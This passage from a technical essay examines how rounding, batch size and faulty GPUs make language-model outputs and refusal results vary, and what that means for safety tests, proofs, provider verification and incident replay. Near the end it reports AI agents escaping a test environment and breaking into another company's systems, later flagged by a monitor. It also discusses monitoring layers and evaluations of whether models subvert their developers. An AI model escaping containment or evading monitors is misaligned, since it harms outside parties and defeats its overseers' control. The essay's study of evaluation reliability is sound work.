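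| Chip type or batch size and AIME problems | Program with its order of operations, including the chip's arithmetic | The same | The same for a single problem; past scores for an average | Intentional stance |
| Atomic adds on a working chip | Physical timing, or a record of the order | The same, where two tokens nearly tie | Intentional stance for easy questions; physical timing where a near-tie decides the result | Intentional stance |
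| Top-k compiler fault | Compiled machine code, plus batch size | The same | Intentional stance if the model recovers; otherwise machine code | Intentional stance, unless the wrong token derails the answer |
| Intermittent circuit fault during an answer | Physical state, which nobody can measure in enough detail | Program, if the error disappears in later steps; otherwise physical state | Intentional stance if the error is small; otherwise physical state, plus the facts that make an answer right | Intentional stance, unless the output is garbled or the program crashes |
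| Model damaged by a faulty node in training, now on healthy hardware | Program with its order of operations, plus the saved weights | Mathematical function with those weights, except at near-ties | Mathematical function with those weights | Mathematical function with those weights |

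## How often a physical description is needed

In the table above, predicting the output requires knowing the chip's physical state only for intermittent circuit faults and, in part, for atomic adds. How much this matters depends on how often defective hardware changes an answer compared with how often ordinary rounding does.

### How often rounding changes the text

The most common of the 80 Feynman texts appeared 78 times in 1,000 answers. Any one answer therefore matches at most 77 of the other 999, so two answers chosen at random differ at least 92 percent of the time.

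That figure applies only to answers of 1,000 tokens. If the model had stopped after 102 tokens, no two answers would have differed. After 103, a pair would have differed only if one answer had "Queens" and the other "New York". The chance of that is 2 × 0.992 × 0.008, or about 1.6 percent.

A rate per token is more useful for estimating how often outputs of other lengths will differ. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, compared requests in batches of various sizes with a deterministic reference run, using greedy decoding in BF16. They counted only the tokens up to the first difference, because after that the two runs are continuing different texts. Across five models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and three benchmarks, between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of tokens changed. The earlier estimate from near-ties, one in 320, is at the low end of this range.

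With the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ, these rates give the following chances that an answer changes somewhere:

| Length of answer | If 0.3 percent of tokens change | If 1.3 percent change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 token | 0.3 percent | 1.3 percent |
| 10 tokens | 3 percent | 12 percent |
| 100 tokens | 26 percent | 73 percent |
| 1,000 tokens | 95 percent | over 99.9 percent |

Khan and R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, provide a check on the formula. They ran Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, on 150 prompts with answers of up to 128 tokens. Processing four prompts together changed 69 percent of the answers, while repeating the original run on 60 of the prompts changed none. Speculative decoding changed about 7 tokens in 1,000. At that rate, the formula predicts that 36 percent of answers will have changed by token 64 and 59 percent by token 128. The measured figures were 32 and 60 percent.

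The formula works less well for a single prompt, because near-ties occur at particular places in a text. At 0.3 percent per token, about a quarter of the Feynman answers should have changed within the first 102 tokens, and none did. The type of task also affects how often answers change. In the speculative decoding test, 41 percent of answers to school mathematics problems changed, compared with 81 percent for a set of easy science questions, where near-ties were almost twice as common. Most tokens have no serious alternative. In their 50 repeated runs, Fu and colleagues found that about 90 percent of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01 percent, and only about 1 percent varied by as much as 5 percent.

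The number format has a larger effect. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared processing requests in a batch of 32 with processing them singly, over 32,640 token choices. The top token changed 320 times in BF16, 45 times in FP16 and never in FP32. A few changes still appear in FP32 when answers are longer. Across the twelve hardware configurations tested by Yuan and colleagues, over 90 percent of one reasoning model's MATH500 answers differed in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32.

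Even a measured rate of zero may not carry over to another setup. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens. With texts of 384 tokens, it changed the lead of the top token at about 54 percent of positions in batches of 8 and 16, but at none in a batch of 32. They conclude that a rate means little unless it is reported with the text length and batch size.

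A changed text often gives the same final answer, as it did in the server-load test described earlier.

Software faults have no comparable base rate, because each lasts until someone fixes it. While active, the faults described earlier affected anything from a few requests in 10,000 to 16 percent of requests in the worst hour.

### Hardware incidents in training clusters

The best recent figure for hardware incidents comes from ByteDance, where AEGIS found 18 in 35 million GPU-hours of training, or about one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days.

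Two older reports give similar intervals. According to Zheng and colleagues, Google saw silent data corruption in its TPU clusters every one to two weeks, a 2023 figure. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in 2024, hardware failed about every 2.78 hours, and Meta attributed 1.4 percent of the failures to silent corruption. That works out to one case every 199 hours, or about eight days. The percentage is based on only six cases, so the true rate could easily have been half or double that.

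These intervals are not directly comparable, because the clusters differed in size and the companies counted different things. Meta's figure covers failures that interrupted training, whereas most AEGIS incidents caused no visible failure. The table converts the figures to a common scale. (Google's is missing because Zheng and colleagues don't give the size of its clusters.)

| What was counted | GPU-hours per event | Interval on 10,000 GPUs |
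| --- | --- | --- |
| All AEGIS incidents | 1.9 million | 8 days |
| AEGIS, first half of the deployment (13 incidents) | 1.3 million | 6 days |
| AEGIS, second half (5 incidents) | 3.5 million | 15 days |
| AEGIS, visible training failures only (3 incidents) | 12 million | 49 days |
| Llama 3, interruptions attributed to silent corruption | 3.2 million | 13 days |

The rows for the two halves are calculated on the assumption that each had the same number of GPU-hours. Lei and colleagues attribute the fall in the rate to the removal of faulty GPUs. The long-run rate therefore depends on both how often chips develop defects and how well the operator searches for them. With so few incidents, chance could also account for part of the fall.

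### The share of chips that are defective

Some companies report the share of defective chips instead of a rate over time. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's data centers cause silent corruption. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and they consider these lower bounds because their tests miss some defects. Meta (2025) also gives a figure of about one in a thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays. Mitra and colleagues note that Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft have discussed the problem too.

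ByteDance's results are consistent with one GPU in a thousand being faulty. If all 35 million GPU-hours came from one cluster of 10,000 GPUs, the cluster ran for 146 days, and its 13 faulty GPUs amount to 1.3 per thousand. Lei and colleagues don't state how many GPUs AEGIS monitored in total. If it monitored more than 10,000, the faulty share was smaller.

Google also measured how often defective chips make errors, by adding checks to thousands of training jobs. The checks covered 1 percent of the running time. The median defective machine-learning chip produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 1,090 hours (about 45 days). If one chip in a thousand is defective and makes errors at this rate, a fleet will produce one wrong output per 1.1 million chip-hours, which is within a factor of two of the AEGIS rate.

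The close agreement is partly luck. Error rates varied so widely among ByteDance's defective GPUs that the worst few chips could produce nearly all the errors, which would put the average error rate far above the median.

### From incidents to answers

If each answer takes one minute on one GPU, one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours works out to about one per 120 million answers.

The result is proportional to the GPU time assumed per answer, here one minute. If an answer takes one GPU-second, which is realistic for a small model that answers many requests at once, the figure is one in 7 billion. A long answer from a large model spread over many GPUs could take much more than one GPU-minute.

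There are also larger problems with this estimate:

- It comes from training. Training runs different kernels and usually keeps the chips busier, which may trigger more faults. But training clusters like ByteDance's also check for errors in ways that most servers do not, so a defective GPU might stay in service longer when it is answering users.
- An incident is not a single wrong result. AEGIS may report one incident after a GPU has made many errors, and the GPU can keep making them until someone removes it. At one answer per minute, a GPU that errs once a day affects one answer in 1,440, while a GPU that errs every few seconds affects them all.
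- Faults cluster on particular operations and input values. One kind of request may fail repeatedly while others on the same GPU never do, so an average over all answers describes neither.
- The count leaves out undetected faults. One GPU set off six AEGIS warnings in a month, but existing diagnostic tools could not reproduce a fault on it.

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in the circuits of an NVIDIA data-center GPU. Only about 1 percent of the corrupted results were infinite or NaN, the most obvious warning signs. An operator who looked only for those values would miss most of the wrong numbers, although a large error may still produce one later in the calculation.

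Most of these problems suggest the true rate is higher than one in 120 million, but a wrong number in the model's computation often doesn't change the answer, as in the fault-injection tests described earlier.

The share of GPUs that are defective roughly limits the share of answers that hardware faults can spoil, because a defective GPU can only spoil answers it helps to compute. If one GPU in a thousand is defective and each answer uses one GPU, faults can spoil at most one answer in a thousand. If each answer uses eight GPUs, the limit is about one in 125. Faults would reach these limits only if every defective GPU stayed in service and spoiled every answer it helped to compute.

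### Operators, users and chip makers

In BF16, a different batch size changes about 26 to 73 percent of 100-token answers. Hardware faults change an estimated one in 120 million, which is between seven and eight orders of magnitude fewer. Even at the ceiling of one in a thousand, they would change answers a few hundred times less often than rounding does. The hardware estimate could therefore be too low by a factor of 100,000, and someone trying to predict an answer's exact text on an ordinary server would still need to know the order of operations far more often than the physical state of a chip.

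Deterministic serving removes the differences due to batch size, so if two runs on the same type of hardware still differ, the likely cause is a software bug or a defective chip. Such a mismatch would be very rare, but an engineer who found one would have good reason to test the hardware.

Ordinary training is an exception. If the backward pass uses atomic adds, predicting the exact final weights requires knowing the timing of the additions at every step, or having a record of it, even if every chip works perfectly.

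At the estimated rate of one hardware incident per 120 million questions, a person who asks a model 100 questions a day would encounter one about every 3,300 years. When that person gets two different answers to the same question, a defective chip is almost never the best explanation.

Hardware faults are a routine problem for the operator of a large fleet. At the AEGIS rate, 100,000 GPUs would have an incident about every 19 hours, and a service that gave a billion answers a day would have about eight incidents in that time. The operator has to consider the condition of individual chips regularly, if only to decide which ones to remove.

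Few operators need to know what is physically wrong with a chip before they replace it. Mitra and colleagues report that Google sends fewer than 10 percent of its defective chips to the manufacturers for detailed analysis, choosing those that seem most worth studying. In 36 percent of those cases, the manufacturer could not reproduce the fault. Manufacturers need the physical explanation more than operators do, because they have to design tests that catch the same defect in the next batch.

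## What safety tests and safety claims can assert

A developer or evaluator might claim that a model refuses a particular harmful prompt, that it misbehaves in fewer than one in *N* cases, or that it provably cannot do a certain thing. Rounding differences can overturn a claim about a single prompt, but they have little effect on most claims about an average rate. A proof holds only if the software and chips match the description the proof starts from.

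### One refusal at temperature zero

Suppose a model with greedy decoding refuses a harmful prompt in 99.2 percent of runs on an ordinary server and complies in the other 0.8 percent. The rate is only an illustration, borrowed from the Feynman prompt. An evaluator who runs the harmful prompt once will almost certainly see a refusal. The chance of seeing the model comply at least once in *n* runs is

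1 − 0.992ⁿ,

which reaches 95 percent at 373 runs.

Even 373 runs can miss it if the evaluator sends them one at a time to an idle server. The batch size is then always one, and with most kernels every run gives the same result. The runs need to cover the range of loads and chip types that users will encounter.

With batch-invariant kernels, a single run of a prompt shows how the model will respond to it every time, as long as the operator serves users with the same software on the same type of chip and the chip works. This claim is narrow because it doesn't cover rewordings of the prompt. It also doesn't cover random sampling, where the model has only a certain probability of refusing, even if the arithmetic is perfectly reproducible.

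### Refusals that change between runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times each with greedy decoding. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the five labels were not all the same for 4.9 to 12.0 percent of the prompts. With random sampling at a temperature of 1.0, this rose to 12.6 to 23.6 percent.

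Some of the disagreement at temperature zero came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer all five times on 154 prompts, but the judge gave mixed labels on 9 of them. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, that would account for about 51 of Qwen's 81 changes. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical answers on 643 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels on only one, so most of Llama's changes probably reflect real differences in the text.

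When a different judge labeled the responses, a single greedy run of Llama agreed with the majority of the five runs on 98.7 percent of prompts. One run is therefore a good guide to how many prompts the model usually refuses, but gives an atypical result on about 11 of the 876. Labels were most often unstable when it was unclear whether the request was harmful. Across all temperatures, they were unstable for 89 percent of requests for copyrighted text and none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

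Unlike Larsen, Kadadekar (2026) deliberately varied the serving conditions in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*. Kadadekar ran safety prompts and ordinary test questions through three small models at batch sizes from 1 to 32, using greedy decoding. An automatic scorer found that the label changed in 0.51 percent of the safety comparisons and 0.14 percent of the others. When Kadadekar read 63 of the changed answers, only 17 showed a real change in behavior. Most of the rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. This lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16 percent, although only one person reviewed the answers.

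In a larger test of 15 models, the rate of changed safety labels ranged from 0 to 2.39 percent. These figures come from automatic scoring, so they probably include similar errors. Safety labels were no more likely to change than labels on ordinary questions. Responses changed from compliance to refusal in 159 cases and from refusal to compliance in 81. The type of safety training had no detectable relation to a model's rate of label changes, but models whose text changed more often also had more label changes, with a correlation of 0.91. An evaluator could therefore identify the models most prone to label changes with little work, by comparing each model's texts at two batch sizes before scoring any refusals.

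Kadadekar then reran, on an H100, 55 of the cases where a label had changed. With standard vLLM, 22 labels changed again, all on safety prompts. With vLLM's batch-invariant mode, no labels or text changed. This is good evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused the 22 changes. It doesn't show how often labels change for prompts in general, because Kadadekar chose the 55 cases for their instability.

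Another experiment changed the content of the other requests in the batch. It found no overall effect, which fits Cankaya's finding that only batch size matters, but it could have missed any effect smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 answers that switched between refusal and compliance, 28 became less safe. Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1 percent of cases, so differences in the actual batch size may explain some of these changes.

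In related experiments, Kadadekar found that quantization, which stores a model's parameters in fewer bits, affected safety results much more than batch size did. Evaluators with limited time should therefore check the number format first.

### No failures in *n* tests

Claims about rates usually come from running many different prompts and counting the failures. If each test fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result. For small *p*, the equation becomes

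*np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* tests produce no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. With one failure in *n* tests, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate below, with 95 percent confidence |
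| --- | --- |
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 876, the size of Larsen's prompt set | 1 in 292 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 360 million | 1 in 120 million |

The last row matches the earlier rough estimate of how often a hardware fault affects an answer. At one GPU-minute per answer, 360 million tests would take six million GPU-hours, so no ordinary safety evaluation can detect faults this rare by reading answers. Operators can measure them far more efficiently by checking the hardware's calculations, as ByteDance does.

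Most claims about rates don't need to account for hardware faults. If an evaluation shows that a model complies with fewer than one in 300 harmful requests, one hardware fault per 120 million answers makes no practical difference to that rate. Most of those faults also would not produce harmful compliance.

Numerical variation matters for stricter claims. Kadadekar's corrected figure of 0.16 percent is about one change in 600 comparisons. If changes in the two directions cancel, the measured refusal rate stays almost the same. But if they all went from refusal to compliance, they alone would put the failure rate above the limit in a claim that the model fails less than once in 1,000 requests.

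The rule of three also requires the tests to resemble real use and to be independent, so running the same 100 prompts ten times doesn't count as 1,000 tests.

### Testing the servers that users reach

Even a large test gives little evidence about servers it never used. Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 harmful prompts on a company's newest chips, finds no failures, and concludes that the failure rate is at most 0.1 percent. Ten percent of users' requests go to older chips, where a software fault makes the model comply with 5 percent of harmful prompts. The failure rate across all requests is then 0.5 percent, five times the bound. If the evaluator had spread the tests across the servers in the same proportions as users' requests, they would have found about 15 failures.

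Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025 showed that the quality of answers on a real service can depend on which server handles the request, although that fault is not known to have affected refusals. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the batch settings and kernels that the operator actually uses. For a service with several kinds of server, that means sampling from all of them, at busy and quiet times, and recording which one produced each answer.

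Safety tests can also miss the effects of defective chips. If one GPU in a thousand is defective, an evaluation that runs entirely on one eight-GPU server has only a 0.8 percent chance of using a defective one. Spreading 300 single-GPU tests over 300 different GPUs raises the chance to 26 percent. A test that runs on a defective GPU would reveal the fault only if it used the affected operation and the resulting error changed the answer.

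### Proofs and physical machines

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will refuse every harmful request, but engineers can prove narrower claims about the software around it. For example, if a program sets a forbidden token's probability to zero before choosing the next token, engineers can easily prove from the mathematical function that sampling never picks that token. The proof doesn't cover the compiled program, where Anthropic's top-k fault probably arose.

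Any proof that depends on scores must account for rounding. Suppose a proof in exact arithmetic shows that the score for refusing is always at least *m* higher than the score for complying. If rounding can change each score by at most *e*, refusing still scores higher for every order of additions as long as *m* is greater than 2*e*. A smaller margin may not be enough. In BF16, for example, rounding two scores of about 20 can turn a lead of 0.1 into a tie.

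The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general objection in *Program Verification* (1988, reprinted 2001). He argued that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm because an algorithm is an abstract object. The effects of a running program depend on the electronics of a physical machine. People can only learn by observation whether the machine behaves as the abstract description requires, and observation never gives the certainty of a proof. He concluded that proving a running program correct was impossible even in principle.

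The article provoked an angry response. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that published it, argued that Fetzer had misrepresented the field, because program verification was never meant to give an absolute guarantee. On this view, a proof shows what the program will do if the machine works as described.

Ladkin (2019) argues in *Fetzer* that program verification can't be impossible in every case. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification, and a specification can be so weak that everything satisfies it. Proving that a program meets such a specification takes a single step, even for a program running on real hardware. This refutes Fetzer's claim as literally stated but doesn't address his main worry, because a specification that every program meets doesn't restrict what the machine will do.

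Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, offers a more practical answer. Proofs about secure systems usually assume that nobody can break the systems' encryption. Each such assumption needs justification, but not necessarily another proof. Engineers can, for example, test a chip to support the assumption that it adds correctly. The blogger egdaylight still defends Fetzer, complaining that most verification researchers have never taken his objection seriously, and that they often speak of a program when they mean some other representation of it.

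Fetzer was right that a proof about a program cannot rule out a worn circuit. But a proof can cover every possible input, which testing cannot, and it can reduce the remaining uncertainty to a list of assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. In Dennett's terms, such a proof is a very reliable prediction from the design stance.

### Random and systematic failures

Safety engineers use different methods for failures caused by wear and failures caused by design mistakes. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, calls these random hardware failures and systematic failures. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a component has degraded. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the system's design, manufacture or operation, and only a change there can remove it.

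The faults in ByteDance's worn GPUs are random hardware failures. Engineers can estimate how often such failures happen and reduce the danger by adding a second chip. If each chip independently made an error in one answer in 120 million, both would err on the same answer about once in 1.4 × 10¹⁶ answers.

The top-k fault was systematic, so adding a second TPU running the same compiled program would probably not have helped. A refusal that flips with the batch size is also systematic, because the same batch size reproduces it, even though it looks random to the user. The most serious failures of language models, such as complying with a cleverly worded harmful request, are systematic too, because every copy of the model has the same weights.

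Estimates of random failure also assume that nobody is causing the faults on purpose, so they put no limit on what an attacker with access to the hardware could do.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several layers of protection, including sandboxes and monitoring, which are meant to ensure that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. This works best when the layers fail for different reasons. If a monitoring model runs on the same serving software as the model it checks, a single software fault could affect both.

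### Checking which model a provider ran

A safety test is not evidence about a service if the provider secretly uses a different model or a lower-precision number format. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison by Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi K2 model. The versions of Kimi K2 offered by some outside companies were only 61 to 72 percent similar to the reference version in their use of software tools.

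A checker with a trusted copy of the model could rerun the prompt and compare the answers. But two runs of the same model often differ because of rounding, so a mismatch would not show that the provider had changed anything. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by checking how large each difference is.

Their main method, Token-DiFR, uses the way that most serving software samples tokens. The software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

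total for token *i* = *s*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is the score, *T* the temperature and *g*ᵢ the random number. The random numbers come from a distribution that makes each token win with exactly the probability it should have. A seed determines all of them, so a checker who knows the seed can add the same random numbers to the scores from the trusted copy.

The checker feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer through the trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is faster than generating the answer again. Because every position uses the provider's earlier tokens, one changed token doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. At each position, the checker calculates how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest total. If the provider picked "New York" with a total of 24.25 when "Queens" had the highest total, 24.30, the gap is 0.05. Rounding could easily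 cause a gap that small, but is much less likely to cause a gap of 3.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models, with up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. More than 98 percent of the tokens matched exactly between honest runs. When they stored the model's parameters in 4 bits instead of 16, the average gap over 300 tokens was enough to distinguish its output from honest output almost perfectly. A smaller change, storing only the cached keys and values in 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

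The checks were less sensitive when honest providers used different GPUs, because the normal differences were larger. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checker could no longer use the average gap to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a bug that picked randomly between the top two tokens 1 percent of the time. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps helped detect both. When the checker used the same type of GPU and software as the provider, it could detect even these small changes within a few thousand tokens.

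The checker also has to decide what counts as honest. For this model, a different serving program that was supposed to do the same calculation produced differences about as large as those from the 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues let users decide whether to accept such a difference.

Another version, Activation-DiFR, compares short fingerprints of the model's activations. It detected 4-bit parameters from two tokens and doesn't need a shared seed. But the provider must compute and send the fingerprints, which don't show that it sampled the tokens correctly.

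Both methods require a trusted copy of the model, so outsiders can use them on open-weight models but need the developer's help with closed ones. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) nevertheless found a similar pattern on OpenAI's API, where thousands of answers with fixed seeds differed at only a small number of token positions. Spot checks like these can show that a provider generally runs the right model, but they would probably miss a defective GPU that spoils a few answers a day.

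### Replaying an incident

After a model does something harmful, investigators need to find out whether the action came from its weights, the serving software or a faulty chip. If they have a full transcript, they can do part of this without repeating the original calculation exactly. They run the saved text through the model once and check the probability of each token, much as Token-DiFR does.

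If the token that began the harmful action had a probability of 30 percent, no fault is needed to explain it, and the same thing will probably happen again. If its probability was one in a billion, and the software was supposed to exclude such unlikely tokens, investigators have good reason to suspect the token-selection software, the hardware or the transcript. They can also run the model many times from the same point to estimate how often it takes the harmful action.

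Neither method can prove that a chip made a mistake. Investigators need a bitwise replay like ByteDance's to prove that, and the replay requires a record of the serving conditions as well as the text. Without that record, a different result could come from ordinary rounding. An operator can save the batch sizes and settings without switching to slower deterministic kernels.

"Replay" can also mean running a saved record of a model's activity past a monitor, which does not require the original calculations to be repeatable. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later ran the recorded activity past its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert at the point in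 the record about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in.

### Serving conditions in published safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". For a language model, that context should include the chips, kernels, number format and range of batch sizes.

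OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for such arguments. They cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. Numerical variation is still relevant, because rounding differences between the sampler and the trainer can make reinforcement learning collapse.

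The article lists checks on training data, stronger sandboxes, live monitoring and tamper-proof transcripts. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a longer summary in Chinese by 卜, adds that another staff member must write a report looking for weaknesses in each safety case, and that any senior reviewer can veto a training run. Neither summary mentions kernels, number formats or hardware faults, but a news summary may leave out technical details.

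Several of these rules would help with such faults anyway. The summary by 卜 reports that OpenAI wants investigators to look for root causes by changing parts of the training or sampling again. If the training isn't deterministic, a different outcome might come from their change or only from a different order of additions, so they would need to repeat each version several times. The guidelines also call for a plan to pause all affected training runs if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case. Evidence that a defective GPU had corrupted the tests supporting that case would seem to be such a problem.

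Outside assessors may be able to check these details. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms under which four organizations began working inside OpenAI in November 2026. Depending on the evaluation, they can see saved versions of models, source code, test data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research, one of the four, will assess whether strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) lead models to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether models have tried to do so during internal use.

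For the claim about evaluations, Apollo would need to know how many independent tests OpenAI ran and whether those tests ran under the same serving conditions that the company's staff use. For the claim about internal use, it would need complete transcripts and a reliable way to find subversion in them. An attempt at subversion counts even if the model would not repeat it at another batch size.
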